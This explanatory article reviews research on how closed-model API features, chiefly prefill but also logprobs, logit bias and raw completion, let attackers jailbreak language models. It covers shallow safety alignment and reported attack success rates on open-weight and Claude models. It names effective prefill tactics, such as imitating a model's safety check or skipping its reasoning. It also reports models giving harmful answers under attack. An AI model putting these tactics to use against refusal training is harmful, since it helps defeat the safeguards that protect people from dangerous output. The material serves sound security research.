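# How API features of closed language models enable attacks that normally need open weights

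## What does a closed model's API hide, and which features give part of it back?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the company's servers and receive text back. These models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. Meta's Llama 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and run or alter them on their own machine.

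Keeping a model's weights secret protects the company's investment and should also block some jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Some of the best-known jailbreak methods work on the model's internals, so an attacker with only API access should be unable to run them. However, four features that providers have offered to ordinary customers weaken this protection. Prefill lets the customer write the start of the model's reply. Log-probabilities show the probability the model assigned to each token, on a log scale. Logit bias raises or lowers the chance of chosen tokens. A raw completion endpoint continues any text without the usual chat format.

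### From request to reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. In an example on an OpenAI help page, "time" has the number 2435, and the same word with a space before it has the number 640. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and GPT-4 has roughly 100,000, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024).

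For any text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit, for how well that token would come next. Carlini and colleagues write the model as $f(p) = \text{softmax}(W \cdot g(p))$. Here $g$ is nearly the whole network. It turns the text $p$ into a list of a few thousand numbers, and the matrix $W$, the last layer, turns that list into one logit per token. The softmax function then makes probabilities out of the logits $z$:

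$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy model has only three possible next words for "The cat slept on the", with logits of 5 for "mat", 3 for "sofa" and 2 for "roof". Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The differences between the logprobs are the same as those between the logits, so anyone who sees all the logprobs knows the logits up to an additive constant.

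A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model repeats the calculation for each next token until it produces one that marks the end. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "mat" from 84% to 98%, and near zero the sampler almost always picks the most likely token. The model computes the next token from the text so far, and the calculation is the same whether the model produced that text or somebody else typed it.

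The chat template turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens for such a model to continue. It puts special tokens around each message to mark where the message starts and ends and whether it comes from the system (the operator's instructions), the user or the assistant (the model itself). It can also end the sequence with tokens that open the assistant's turn, which the model then continues. Chat models are still language models, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, points out. OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, states that the application sets the role of each message, while the model generates the assistant's content and the signal that ends the turn.

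On an ordinary chat endpoint, the provider's servers format the conversation into a sequence of tokens, and the customer can't edit that sequence. With an open-weight model, the user does the formatting. For example, OpenAI documents code that renders a conversation into tokens for its open-weight gpt-oss models, and anyone who runs that code can change any token before the model receives it.

### What text-only access rules out

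Researchers sort access to a model into levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows the names of these levels from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and studying outputs. White-box access means full access to the model, including its weights, internal activations and gradients, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access covers the wide range between them, where the user gets some internal information, such as the probabilities used for sampling.

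Gradients are the most valuable thing a closed model's API hides from an attacker. A gradient shows, for each position in the prompt, which changes would make a chosen output more likely, so the attacker doesn't have to guess what to change. The standard example of an attack that uses gradients is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It builds an adversarial suffix, an often meaningless string that the attacker appends to a request to make the model comply. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG with a 20-token suffix for 250 rounds, with 512 candidate changes per round. Without gradients, an attacker can still try changes blindly, but needs some way to tell which ones help.

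An attacker who can read every token's probability can compare requests that the model refuses. Suppose one version of a request gives an agreeable opening word a probability of 0.01% and a second version gives it 0.03%. Both get a refusal, so someone who sees only the text can't tell which is better, but the logprobs of −9.2 and −8.1 show that it is the second.

The other two powers need no search. An attacker with the weights can alter decoding, the step that chooses a token from the model's probabilities, to forbid some words or force others. They can also edit any text the model reads, including the part meant to be the model's own reply. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, note that writing the start of the reply is straightforward on any open-weight model because the user can modify the chat template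 directly.

### The four features

Each of these features gives back some of these powers, and each had an ordinary commercial reason to exist. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written for older models, recommends prefill for keeping replies in a fixed format. One harmless example asks for Claude's favourite colour and prefills a reply that says it would pick green "because", leaving Claude to supply the reason. Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer accept a prefill, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software vendor Agno. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* lists confidence scores and autocomplete among the uses of logprobs, and Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes a program that flags a classification for human review when the top two answers' scores are too close.

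| Feature | White-box power it partly restores | Ordinary purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Editing the text the model reads, at one place: the start of its reply | Fixing a format, skipping a preamble, keeping a role |
| Top-k logprobs (the k likeliest tokens at each position) | Reading every token's probability | Measuring how confident the model is |
| Logit bias | Altering decoding | Banning or favouring particular words |
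| Raw completion endpoint | Editing the text the model reads, with no chat template imposed | Continuing a text from where it stops |

Prefill, raw completion, logprobs and logit bias don't return gradients or activations, and none of them lets the customer change the weights. Prefill and raw completion let the customer control what the model reads. Logprobs only reveal token probabilities the model computes. Logit bias changes what the model outputs without changing the prompt or the network.

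In the toy model, an API that returns the top two logprobs would show −0.17 for "mat" and −2.17 for "sofa" and hide "roof". Logit bias acts before the model's probabilities are computed. According to OpenAI's API reference, the server adds a number chosen by the customer, from −100 to 100, to a token's logit before sampling. Adding 3 to the logit of "roof" raises its probability from 4% to 47%, and subtracting 100 effectively removes the word. Real models respond less predictably. In a recipe example on OpenAI's help page, a bias of 1 often failed to produce the word "microwave", 10 produced it too often, and 5 was about right.

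The same page shows how a chat endpoint differs from raw completion. The text describes calling a completions endpoint with "Once upon a", but the sample code calls the chat endpoint and needs a system message telling the model to finish the user's sentences. A raw completion endpoint would not need this instruction because it only continues the text.

The usual access levels don't fit these features well. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class logprobs, logits and a choice of sampling method as grey-box. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, use only two levels and class attacks that use logits as white-box. Carlini and colleagues call their commercial targets black-box, although their attack depends on logit bias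 and logprobs.

Existing classifications of model access account for prefill least well. The overviews in both Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues omit it, presumably because it discloses nothing about the model's internals. Andriushchenko and colleagues list their access to Claude as "Tokens", one step below the "Logprobs" they had for OpenAI's models, but they attack most of the Claude models by writing the first words of the reply, which text-only access would not have allowed. It makes more sense to count prefill as grey-box access too, because control over the model's input format is as useful to an attacker as information about its internals.

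### Refusal, and how researchers count its failures

All of these attacks target refusal training. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe it as further training in which developers guide a model towards answers that people judge safe and towards refusing potentially harmful queries. This training changes the model's weights, and therefore its probabilities, so that the opening words of a refusal become by far the most likely continuation after a harmful request. Other continuations remain possible, with small probabilities, and a prefill puts the model past the point where the refusal would have begun.

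The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. Because there may be hundreds of replies to read, researchers usually use a judge to decide which ones count as compliance. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a purpose-built classifier or another language model with written instructions. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 requests from a collection called AdvBench, had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 10, and counted only a 10 as a success.

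That sounds strict, and they reported 100% success on many models. But a success rate depends on at least three choices besides the attack, and papers make those choices differently.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the number of tries. Most studies count a request as broken if the judge marks any one of several replies as a success. If each try has a chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, then $K$ tries succeed at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that was flawed because the attacks had unequal numbers of tries. Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the decoding settings, had scored 89% against GCG's 31% on a Llama 2 model, but it had 392 replies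 per request to choose from, while GCG had one.

When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the decoding experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate of a single try stayed near 20% under almost every setting, and only the best-of-many rate rose with temperature. At least in this case, changing the decoding settings helped the attacker much less than repeating the request. They also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of that model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods, the logprob-guided attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, scored 88%. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but any attack that uses many tries should beat this baseline before anyone attributes its success to its method.

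The choice of judge matters even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 AdvBench requests. One attack translates the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a list of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged by a language model using the instructions of StrongREJECT, which scores replies on whether they are specific and convincing. This moved the attack from first place to last. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help the attacker. Stricter judges also disagree with each other. A fine-tuned classifier gave an attack based on nested fiction 0%, while the StrongREJECT-style judge gave it 37.3%. The study has no human labels to check which judge was right.

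Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six widely used judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. The best, JADES, splits each request into sub-questions and scores the answers. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and wrongly marked 5.8% of the failures as successes. StrongREJECT came second on both sets. On the second set, which left out plain refusals and kept only the ambiguous replies, the judge from JailbreakBench had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that people had labelled about one in three of its "successes" as failures.

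With a judge error rate of 5.8%, an attack that never works would still score 5.8% with one try per request. With ten tries, any one of which can count as a success, it would score about 45% if the judge's errors were independent. They probably aren't, so the true inflation should be smaller, but it would still make the attack look more successful than it is.

A third problem is that request sets include some "harmful" requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests and found questions about how to use adult dating apps. Of its ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the set without any attack.

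Judges can also err more on one model than on another. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is $\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$, where TPR is the share of real successes the judge passes and FPR is the share of failures it passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a 100% success rate for it, but say in a footnote that when they read the replies themselves, they found that the judge, GPT-4, had passed a number of harmless ones, a problem they saw on no other model.

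## Why does writing the first words of the reply weaken refusal?

A prefill moves the point at which the model starts writing its own reply. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the attack in those terms. Write $x$ for the request and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the reply. Normally the model draws its first token from

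$$y_1 \sim P(\cdot \mid x)$$

and each later one from $P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. In a prefill attack the user fixes the first $k$ tokens, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the first token that the model draws itself is

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The weights, the request and the sampler stay the same.

Suppose a model responds to a harmful request by opening with a refusal 99% of the time and with an agreeable phrase 1% of the time. Suppose also that after the agreeable phrase, it goes back to refusing 10% of the time and complies 90% of the time. Without a prefill, one try gets a compliant answer with probability 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.9%. If the user prefills the agreeable phrase, that probability rises to 90%. An attacker without prefill would need about 255 independent tries to have a 90% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. The model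 was already likely to comply after an agreeable opening, but ordinary users almost never saw this because the model so rarely wrote that opening itself.

### The shallow-alignment hypothesis

In this toy model, safety training has lowered the first factor and left the second unchanged. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that real models have the same flaw. They call it shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its output.

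Qi and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which both come in a chat version and a base version that hasn't been trained to refuse. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began its reply with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then started the base models' replies with refusal phrases like these. Without a prefilled phrase, the base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the base Gemma to 85.4%. The most effective phrase cut those rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, and the least effective cut them to 16.4% and 14.1%. A model with no safety training will mostly finish a refusal that has been started for it, presumably because texts that begin this way in its training data continue as refusals. So safety training could get most of its visible effect just by making the opening words of a refusal likely.

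To see whether training takes this shortcut, they compared the chat and base models token by token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Suppose the toy chat model refuses at the first token with probability 0.99 and its base version with probability 0.20. The divergence between them is 1.54. After the agreeable phrase, the probabilities fall to 0.10 and 0.05, and the divergence drops to 0.02.

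The real models behaved much like this. Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to the 330 instructions, fed those answers to the base and chat versions of each model, and measured how much the two versions' predictions diverged at every position. The predictions diverged far more over the first few tokens than later, so a few words into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted roughly what the base model did.

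They also used the openings of those answers as prefills. Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers when asked directly, but it gave them for 42.1% of the instructions after 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. The first five tokens accounted for most of the increase, and the rate levelled off well below 100%. So even this model, the standard example of shallow alignment, could still sometimes avoid a harmful answer after 40 prefilled tokens.

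In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a similar measurement, but compared Llama 2 7B Chat with a copy they had fine-tuned until it answered over 95% of malicious questions, rather than with a base model. Across 500 samples, the divergence between the two models fell as the reply grew longer. The models also shared more than half of their ten most likely next tokens, and this overlap rose with length. The 13B chat model diverged more from the fine-tuned 7B copy than the 7B chat model did, which Zhao and colleagues interpreted as better resistance. That interpretation is shaky, because models of different sizes would differ somewhat anyway.

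Qi and colleagues suggest that training produces this pattern because of a gap in its examples. People who write example answers for training don't start explaining how to do something harmful and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises replies the model itself wrote, has the same gap because once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings to penalise.

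Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain mathematically why training a model to imitate written refusals can mostly affect the first few tokens. Training raises each correct token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, $1-p$ is 0.95. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.98 because the earlier words leave few alternatives, $1-p$ is 0.02, and training barely changes the model's prediction of that word. Lyu and colleagues prove that the updates concentrate on early tokens if, after some point, the base model gives each next token a probability close to 1.

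Lyu and colleagues measured the probability of the next token in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size, and the researchers present the measurement as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

### What later work confirmed and changed

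Models released after Llama 2 have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a 25-token harmful prefill cut refusal on AdvBench from about 100% to below 10% across several families of open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also tested much longer prefills, taken from the answers of a deliberately misaligned GPT model. With a 500-token prefill, Gemma 2 9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the request set. A version given the deeper training that Qi and colleagues had proposed refused 47% to 61%. The training helped a good deal, but its effect weakened as the prefill grew.

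Lyu and colleagues have evidence that the first few tokens of a reply aren't special, although the word "shallow" suggests they are. They cut a refusal off at a random point, inserted a short harmful passage, and let the model continue from there. This worked more than 75% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B. In a version of the Llama model with some further refusal training, a 25-token passage succeeded in 76.6% of cases when it came partway through a refusal and in 75.3% when it opened the reply. The model follows the direction of the most recent text, even if the reply began as a refusal. Through an API the attack is still a prefill, because the user writes the whole partial reply, including the refusal.

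Not every safety-trained model shows the early spike in divergence. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times more strongly than standard preference training did. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learned to assess the request before answering, and its divergence appeared around that assessment. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) found high divergence throughout the reply after safety training based on reasoning. Shallow alignment now seems to result from the way refusal is usually trained, and other training can reduce it.

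### Inside the model during an attack

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines whether a model under a prefill attack stops representing the request as harmful, or still represents the harm and complies anyway. Token probabilities can't distinguish between the two, so the paper studies the internals of four small open-weight chat models: Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, SmolLM2 at 1.7 billion and Phi-3-mini at 3.8 billion. The attack used a three-word affirmative opening on requests from AdvBench. It cut refusal from 100% to 3% on the smallest Qwen model, and refusal on the other three fell to between 0% and 5%. Refusal under attack was somewhat higher on larger models, at 24% on a 7B Qwen model and 15% on a 14B Phi-3 model.

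Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from benign ones at the last token of the prompt. On the 1.5B Qwen model, the harmful requests that the model answered under attack had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for those it refused and 0.055 for benign requests. Across the four models, the average score for answered harmful requests ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

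Part of this result is true by construction, as Kwon acknowledges. The model computes its reading of the prompt before it reaches the prefill, so the prefill can't alter that reading. The experiment also shows that the harm signal was strong to begin with, and that the model's compliance wasn't due to mistaking the request for a harmless one. The strength of the signal was still related to whether the model refused. With a weaker prefill, the model still refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. Given one refused and one answered request, the probe's score identified the refused one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance.

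Kwon next added the probe's "harm" pattern back into the 1.5B model's activations at the positions of the reply while the model was under attack. Adding it over the prefill and roughly the first seven generated tokens brought refusal back to 42%. Extending it to the whole 18-token continuation gave 41%, and adding it over the second half alone gave 6%, even at double strength. Some of the recovery came from disruption alone. In the main version of this test, the harm pattern restored refusal to 48%, while random patterns of the same size averaged 14% and in one case reached 60%.

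Kwon got a cleaner result by measuring how the model's activations differ between a normal refusal and an attacked reply, then adding that difference early in the attacked reply. Refusal rose to 74% on 100 requests that Kwon had not used to compute the difference. Adding a random change of the same size did not restore any refusals.

Kwon then investigated how the prefill continues to influence the output once the model starts generating its own text. Attention is the part of the network that lets each new token use information from earlier ones. Kwon cut the attention from generated tokens to the prefill and, as a control, removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

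| Attention removed (Qwen2.5-1.5B, 100 harmful requests) | Replies that refuse | Replies with harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| To the prefill, early in the reply | 24% | 18% |
| To the prefill, late in the reply | 4% | 53% |
| To the prefill, throughout | 29% | 3% |
| To other parts of the prompt, early in the reply | 1% | 50% |

The early cut restored 21 percentage points of refusal compared with one fixed run of the control (95% confidence interval, 12 to 30). The result was nearly the same for Phi-3-mini, which refused 25% of the time with the early cut and 1% in the control. Harmful content fell by more than refusal rose, so many of the altered replies neither refused nor provided harmful content.

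The prefill seems to work mostly through a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the text in front of it, rather than by suppressing a safety mechanism. Kwon tested this by repeating the attention cut on the base version of the 1.5B model, which has had no safety training. If the prefill worked by suppressing a safety mechanism, the cut should have had little effect there. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the control stayed at 64%. On the 7B base model, it fell from 68% to 30%. Safety training does affect what happens after the cut. The chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

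This fits another result from Zhang and colleagues. When they inserted the special tokens that open an assistant turn into the middle of a harmful reply, most well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time. The models still had enough information to detect the harm, but they mostly didn't use it to refuse while continuing a sentence.

Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two models, both under 4 billion parameters. On the 7B Qwen chat model, cutting attention still reduced harmful content but didn't clearly bring refusals back. On the small models, about three quarters of the attacked replies still contained no refusal after the early cut, so attention to the prefill explains only part of the effect. The cut can't affect the first generated token, because the model computes it at the last position of the prefill. The harm probe's scores also depend on phrasing, averaging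 0.97 on AdvBench requests but 0.49 on unsafe requests from another collection.

Kwon also found no single attention head or attention layer whose removal made a model comply while leaving it coherent. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites studies whose results seem to conflict with this. One traces safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and another bypasses it through a single neuron. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Kwon removed heads one at a time, not fifty together, and didn't test individual neurons.

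### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues at the research institute FAR.AI ran the widest test of the attack itself. They tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six providers. For each of 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they generated five versions of each kind of prefill, which gives an attacker 115 tries per request. A reply counted as a success only if two separate judge models rated it as strongly helpful to the harmful purpose.

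Because so many tries would inflate any success rate, the study included a control that sent each request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests in this control, so prefills could raise the rate only a little further. They made a large difference for other models, raising the rate for Qwen3-30B from 23.5% to 89.9%. Among the six large recent models that the study highlights, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for four others. With all 23 kinds available, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every model, and 75% for the most resistant one, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models in a family were generally no safer than smaller ones.

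The attack's success depended heavily on the content of the prefill. A generic offer to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average, and one that named the subject of the request on 47.1%. The three most effective kinds averaged between 67% and 74%. They imitated an internal system message, cited an invented scholarly source, or announced the instructions as if they were about to follow. Zhao and colleagues had already cited a similar result for Llama 2, where forcing the reply to begin with one agreeable word worked only 33% of the time. These results don't fit a simple version of the shallow-alignment hypothesis, in which any opening that isn't a refusal is enough. The prefill has to steer the model toward a particular harmful answer. Three generic words were enough for Kwon's small models, which is another reason to be cautious about applying that study to larger ones.

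Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, so an attacker can prefill either one. When the prefill was placed at the start of the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and often refused in their final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these responses as successful attacks because anyone running the model can read both parts.

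OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted better. Prefills in its reasoning worked on only 25% of requests, even with all 23 kinds combined. But when the attackers left the reasoning section empty and prefilled the final answer, the attack worked on at least 99% of requests. A prefill that imitated the model's own safety check approving the request worked on 92.2%. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a similar imitation worked on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general-purpose prefill. When the attackers also ended the reasoning early, the imitation worked on 83.8%.

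Skipping the reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on a set of mathematics problems by between 10 and 54 percentage points, from a normal score of 96.2%, while the imitated safety check lowered it by 4.8 points. The harmful requests in the study needed little reasoning, so the reported success rates may not hold for technically harder requests. Struppek and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct.

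Prefilling with all the available kinds of prefill worked about as well as an attack that requires the weights, which is to edit them to remove refusal. After editing, Qwen3-Next Thinking complied with 78.2% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct with 91.6% and gpt-oss-120b with 98.3%. A judge model rated the prefilled model's answers better in 86.9% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b, but rated the edited models' answers better in 85.8% and 92.2% of pairs for the two Qwen models. An attacker who controls the start of the reply can therefore overcome refusal without access to the weights, though the answers are sometimes less detailed.

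Refusal training in closed models probably has similar weaknesses. gpt-oss comes from a company that also sells closed models, and Zhang and colleagues saw refusal collapse under longer prefills in Claude Sonnet 4 too. But the open-weight results measure refusal training alone, and how well an attack works on a closed model also depends on the safeguards around it. The provider can add input and output filters that the customer can't switch off. If it hides the model's reasoning, an attacker who gets harmful text there but a refusal in the final answer sees only the refusal. Leaving the reasoning section empty requires control over the special tokens that mark it, which an API that accepts prefills as ordinary text may not provide. Success rates from open models therefore can't be used as estimates for Claude or GPT. Outside researchers also can't repeat Kwon's interventions on those models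 without the weights, so evidence about them has to come from attacks through the API.

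## How well has prefill worked against Claude and other commercial models?

Claude models were hard to jailbreak in early 2024. Several published automated attacks had success rates between 0% and 4% on Claude 2.0, and the best earlier result, 61%, was measured on a different set of requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues then used prefill and reported a 100% success rate on seven Claude models, from Claude Instant 1.2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had given them free access to the models for the evaluation.

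Those results are now out of date. Claude models from version 4.6 on reject a prefill, and the model reports that Anthropic (2026) published in October cover Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which are several generations newer than the models tested. But the 2024 experiments still show in unusual detail how prefill affected a closed model, because the full results separate its effect from that of the rest of the attack.

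### How much of the 100% came from prefill

The attack had two parts. The first was a prompt template, a fixed text with a slot for the harmful request, which pushed the model towards an agreeable opening. Andriushchenko and colleagues had tuned it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and for Claude they split it between the system prompt and the user's message. The second was the prefill, which put that agreeable opening, including the subject of the request, directly into Claude's reply. The researchers tested each part alone and both together on their 50 AdvBench requests, again counting a reply as a success only if GPT-4 scored it 10 out of 10.

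| Model | Template only, 1 try | Prefill only, 1 try | Both, 1 try | Both, up to 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 72% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 16% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 64% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

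On average, a single try succeeded 30% of the time with the template, 45% with the prefill and 80% with both. The combination often did much better than either method alone. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the template worked on 2% of requests and the prefill on 34%. If their chances of working had been independent, using both would have worked on about 35% of requests, but it worked on 98%.

Prefill made no measurable difference on Claude 2.0, where the template alone already had a 92% success rate. That rate depended on putting most of the template in the system prompt. With the whole template in the user's message, the success rate was 6%.

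The headline figure of 100% also depends on the number of tries. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with every request on the first try. Five of the other models needed up to ten tries, and Claude 2.1 needed up to 100. With 50 requests, each one changes the rate by two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. For Claude 3 Haiku with both parts and one try, the paper reports 96% in one table and 100% in another.

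Repeated tries helped less when the attackers used prefill without the template. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 36% with one try to 66% with ten. If every request had a 36% chance of succeeding on each try, about 99% would have succeeded within ten tries. Some requests must therefore have been much harder than others, and the attackers needed the template as well for those.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried to jailbreak Claude without prefill. They used random search on GPT-4, guided by its logprobs, to find an adversarial suffix, then added it to their template for Claude. With up to 100 tries, this worked on 96% to 100% of requests for Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Removing prefill from the API would have made those four models only slightly safer against these attackers. The suffix worked on 54% of requests for Claude Instant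 1.2 and 0% for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus.

Prefill made the clearest difference on Claude 3 Opus. The template failed on every request, with or without the suffix, even after 100 tries. Prefill alone worked on 64% of requests on the first try and 96% within ten tries.

### Which successes were real

Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the Claude replies with both GPT-4 and a rule-based judge, which looks for stock refusal phrases. For the full attack with up to ten tries, the rule-based judge gave success rates between 86% and 98% on the six models other than Claude 2.1, so the two judges mostly agreed.

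The GPT-4 and rule-based judges agreed much less about prefill alone. On Claude 3 Haiku with up to ten tries, GPT-4 counted 98% of attacks as successful, while the rule-based judge counted 32%. This gap is surprising because the rule-based judge checks for a list of refusal phrases, which is normally the more lenient test. One possible explanation is that Haiku gave harmful answers but added warnings or apologies that contained phrases on the list. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared two further judges, Llama 3 70B and Llama Guard 2, on ten models, none of them Claude, so their comparison can't settle the question.

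The figures for Claude 2.1 are the least reliable. With both parts of the attack and one try, GPT-4 counted 14% of its replies as successful attacks, while the rule-based judge counted 68%. Andriushchenko and colleagues print two of the false positives they found for this model. In both, Claude 2.1 began with the agreeable phrase and then copied the template's empty outline without giving any instructions. GPT-4 scored both replies 10 out of 10, and the rule-based judge also counted them as successful.

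Allowing up to 100 tries per request also gave the judge many more chances to wrongly count a harmless reply as a successful attack. The 100% success rate for Claude 2.1 is best read as an upper limit. Andriushchenko and colleagues call Claude 2.1 the most robust Claude model they tested.

Even a genuine 10 out of 10 doesn't mean the answer would help an attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker could get more detail by asking follow-up questions. They show one such exchange with Claude 3 Sonnet but don't measure how often this works.

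### Fixed and optimised prefills in 2025

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested prefill on a wider range of commercial models in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*. They chose six that they said accepted it: DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek offered prefill as a beta feature called "chat prefix completion". OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo, including GPT-4o, did not support prefill.

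An API can accept a partial assistant message without treating it as a prefill. With a prefill, the server leaves the assistant's turn open and the model continues the text. If the server instead closes that turn and opens a new one, the model starts a fresh reply after a complete message it didn't write, called a fabricated turn. Li and colleagues count GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models that support prefill, but if OpenAI's server closed the message, their results for that model measure the effect of fabricated turns instead.

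They compared two kinds of attack on all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. A fixed prefill used the same generic offer of help every time. An optimised prefill started from a simple phrase or from nothing, and a second language model, the attacker, kept rewriting it. If $q$ is the request, $p_i$ the current prefill and $r_i$ the target model's last reply, the attacker $A$ writes the next prefill as

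$$p_{i+1} = A(q, p_i, r_i)$$

and the target model $M$ answers with $r_{i+1} = M(q, p_{i+1})$. The instructions to the attacker suggested logical arguments, appeals to authority and role-play. A third model judged each reply, and the loop stopped at the first success or at a set limit.

This search needs only the text of the replies, so it works on models that don't return logprobs. The attacker reads the target's response to each prefill and uses it to adjust the next one.

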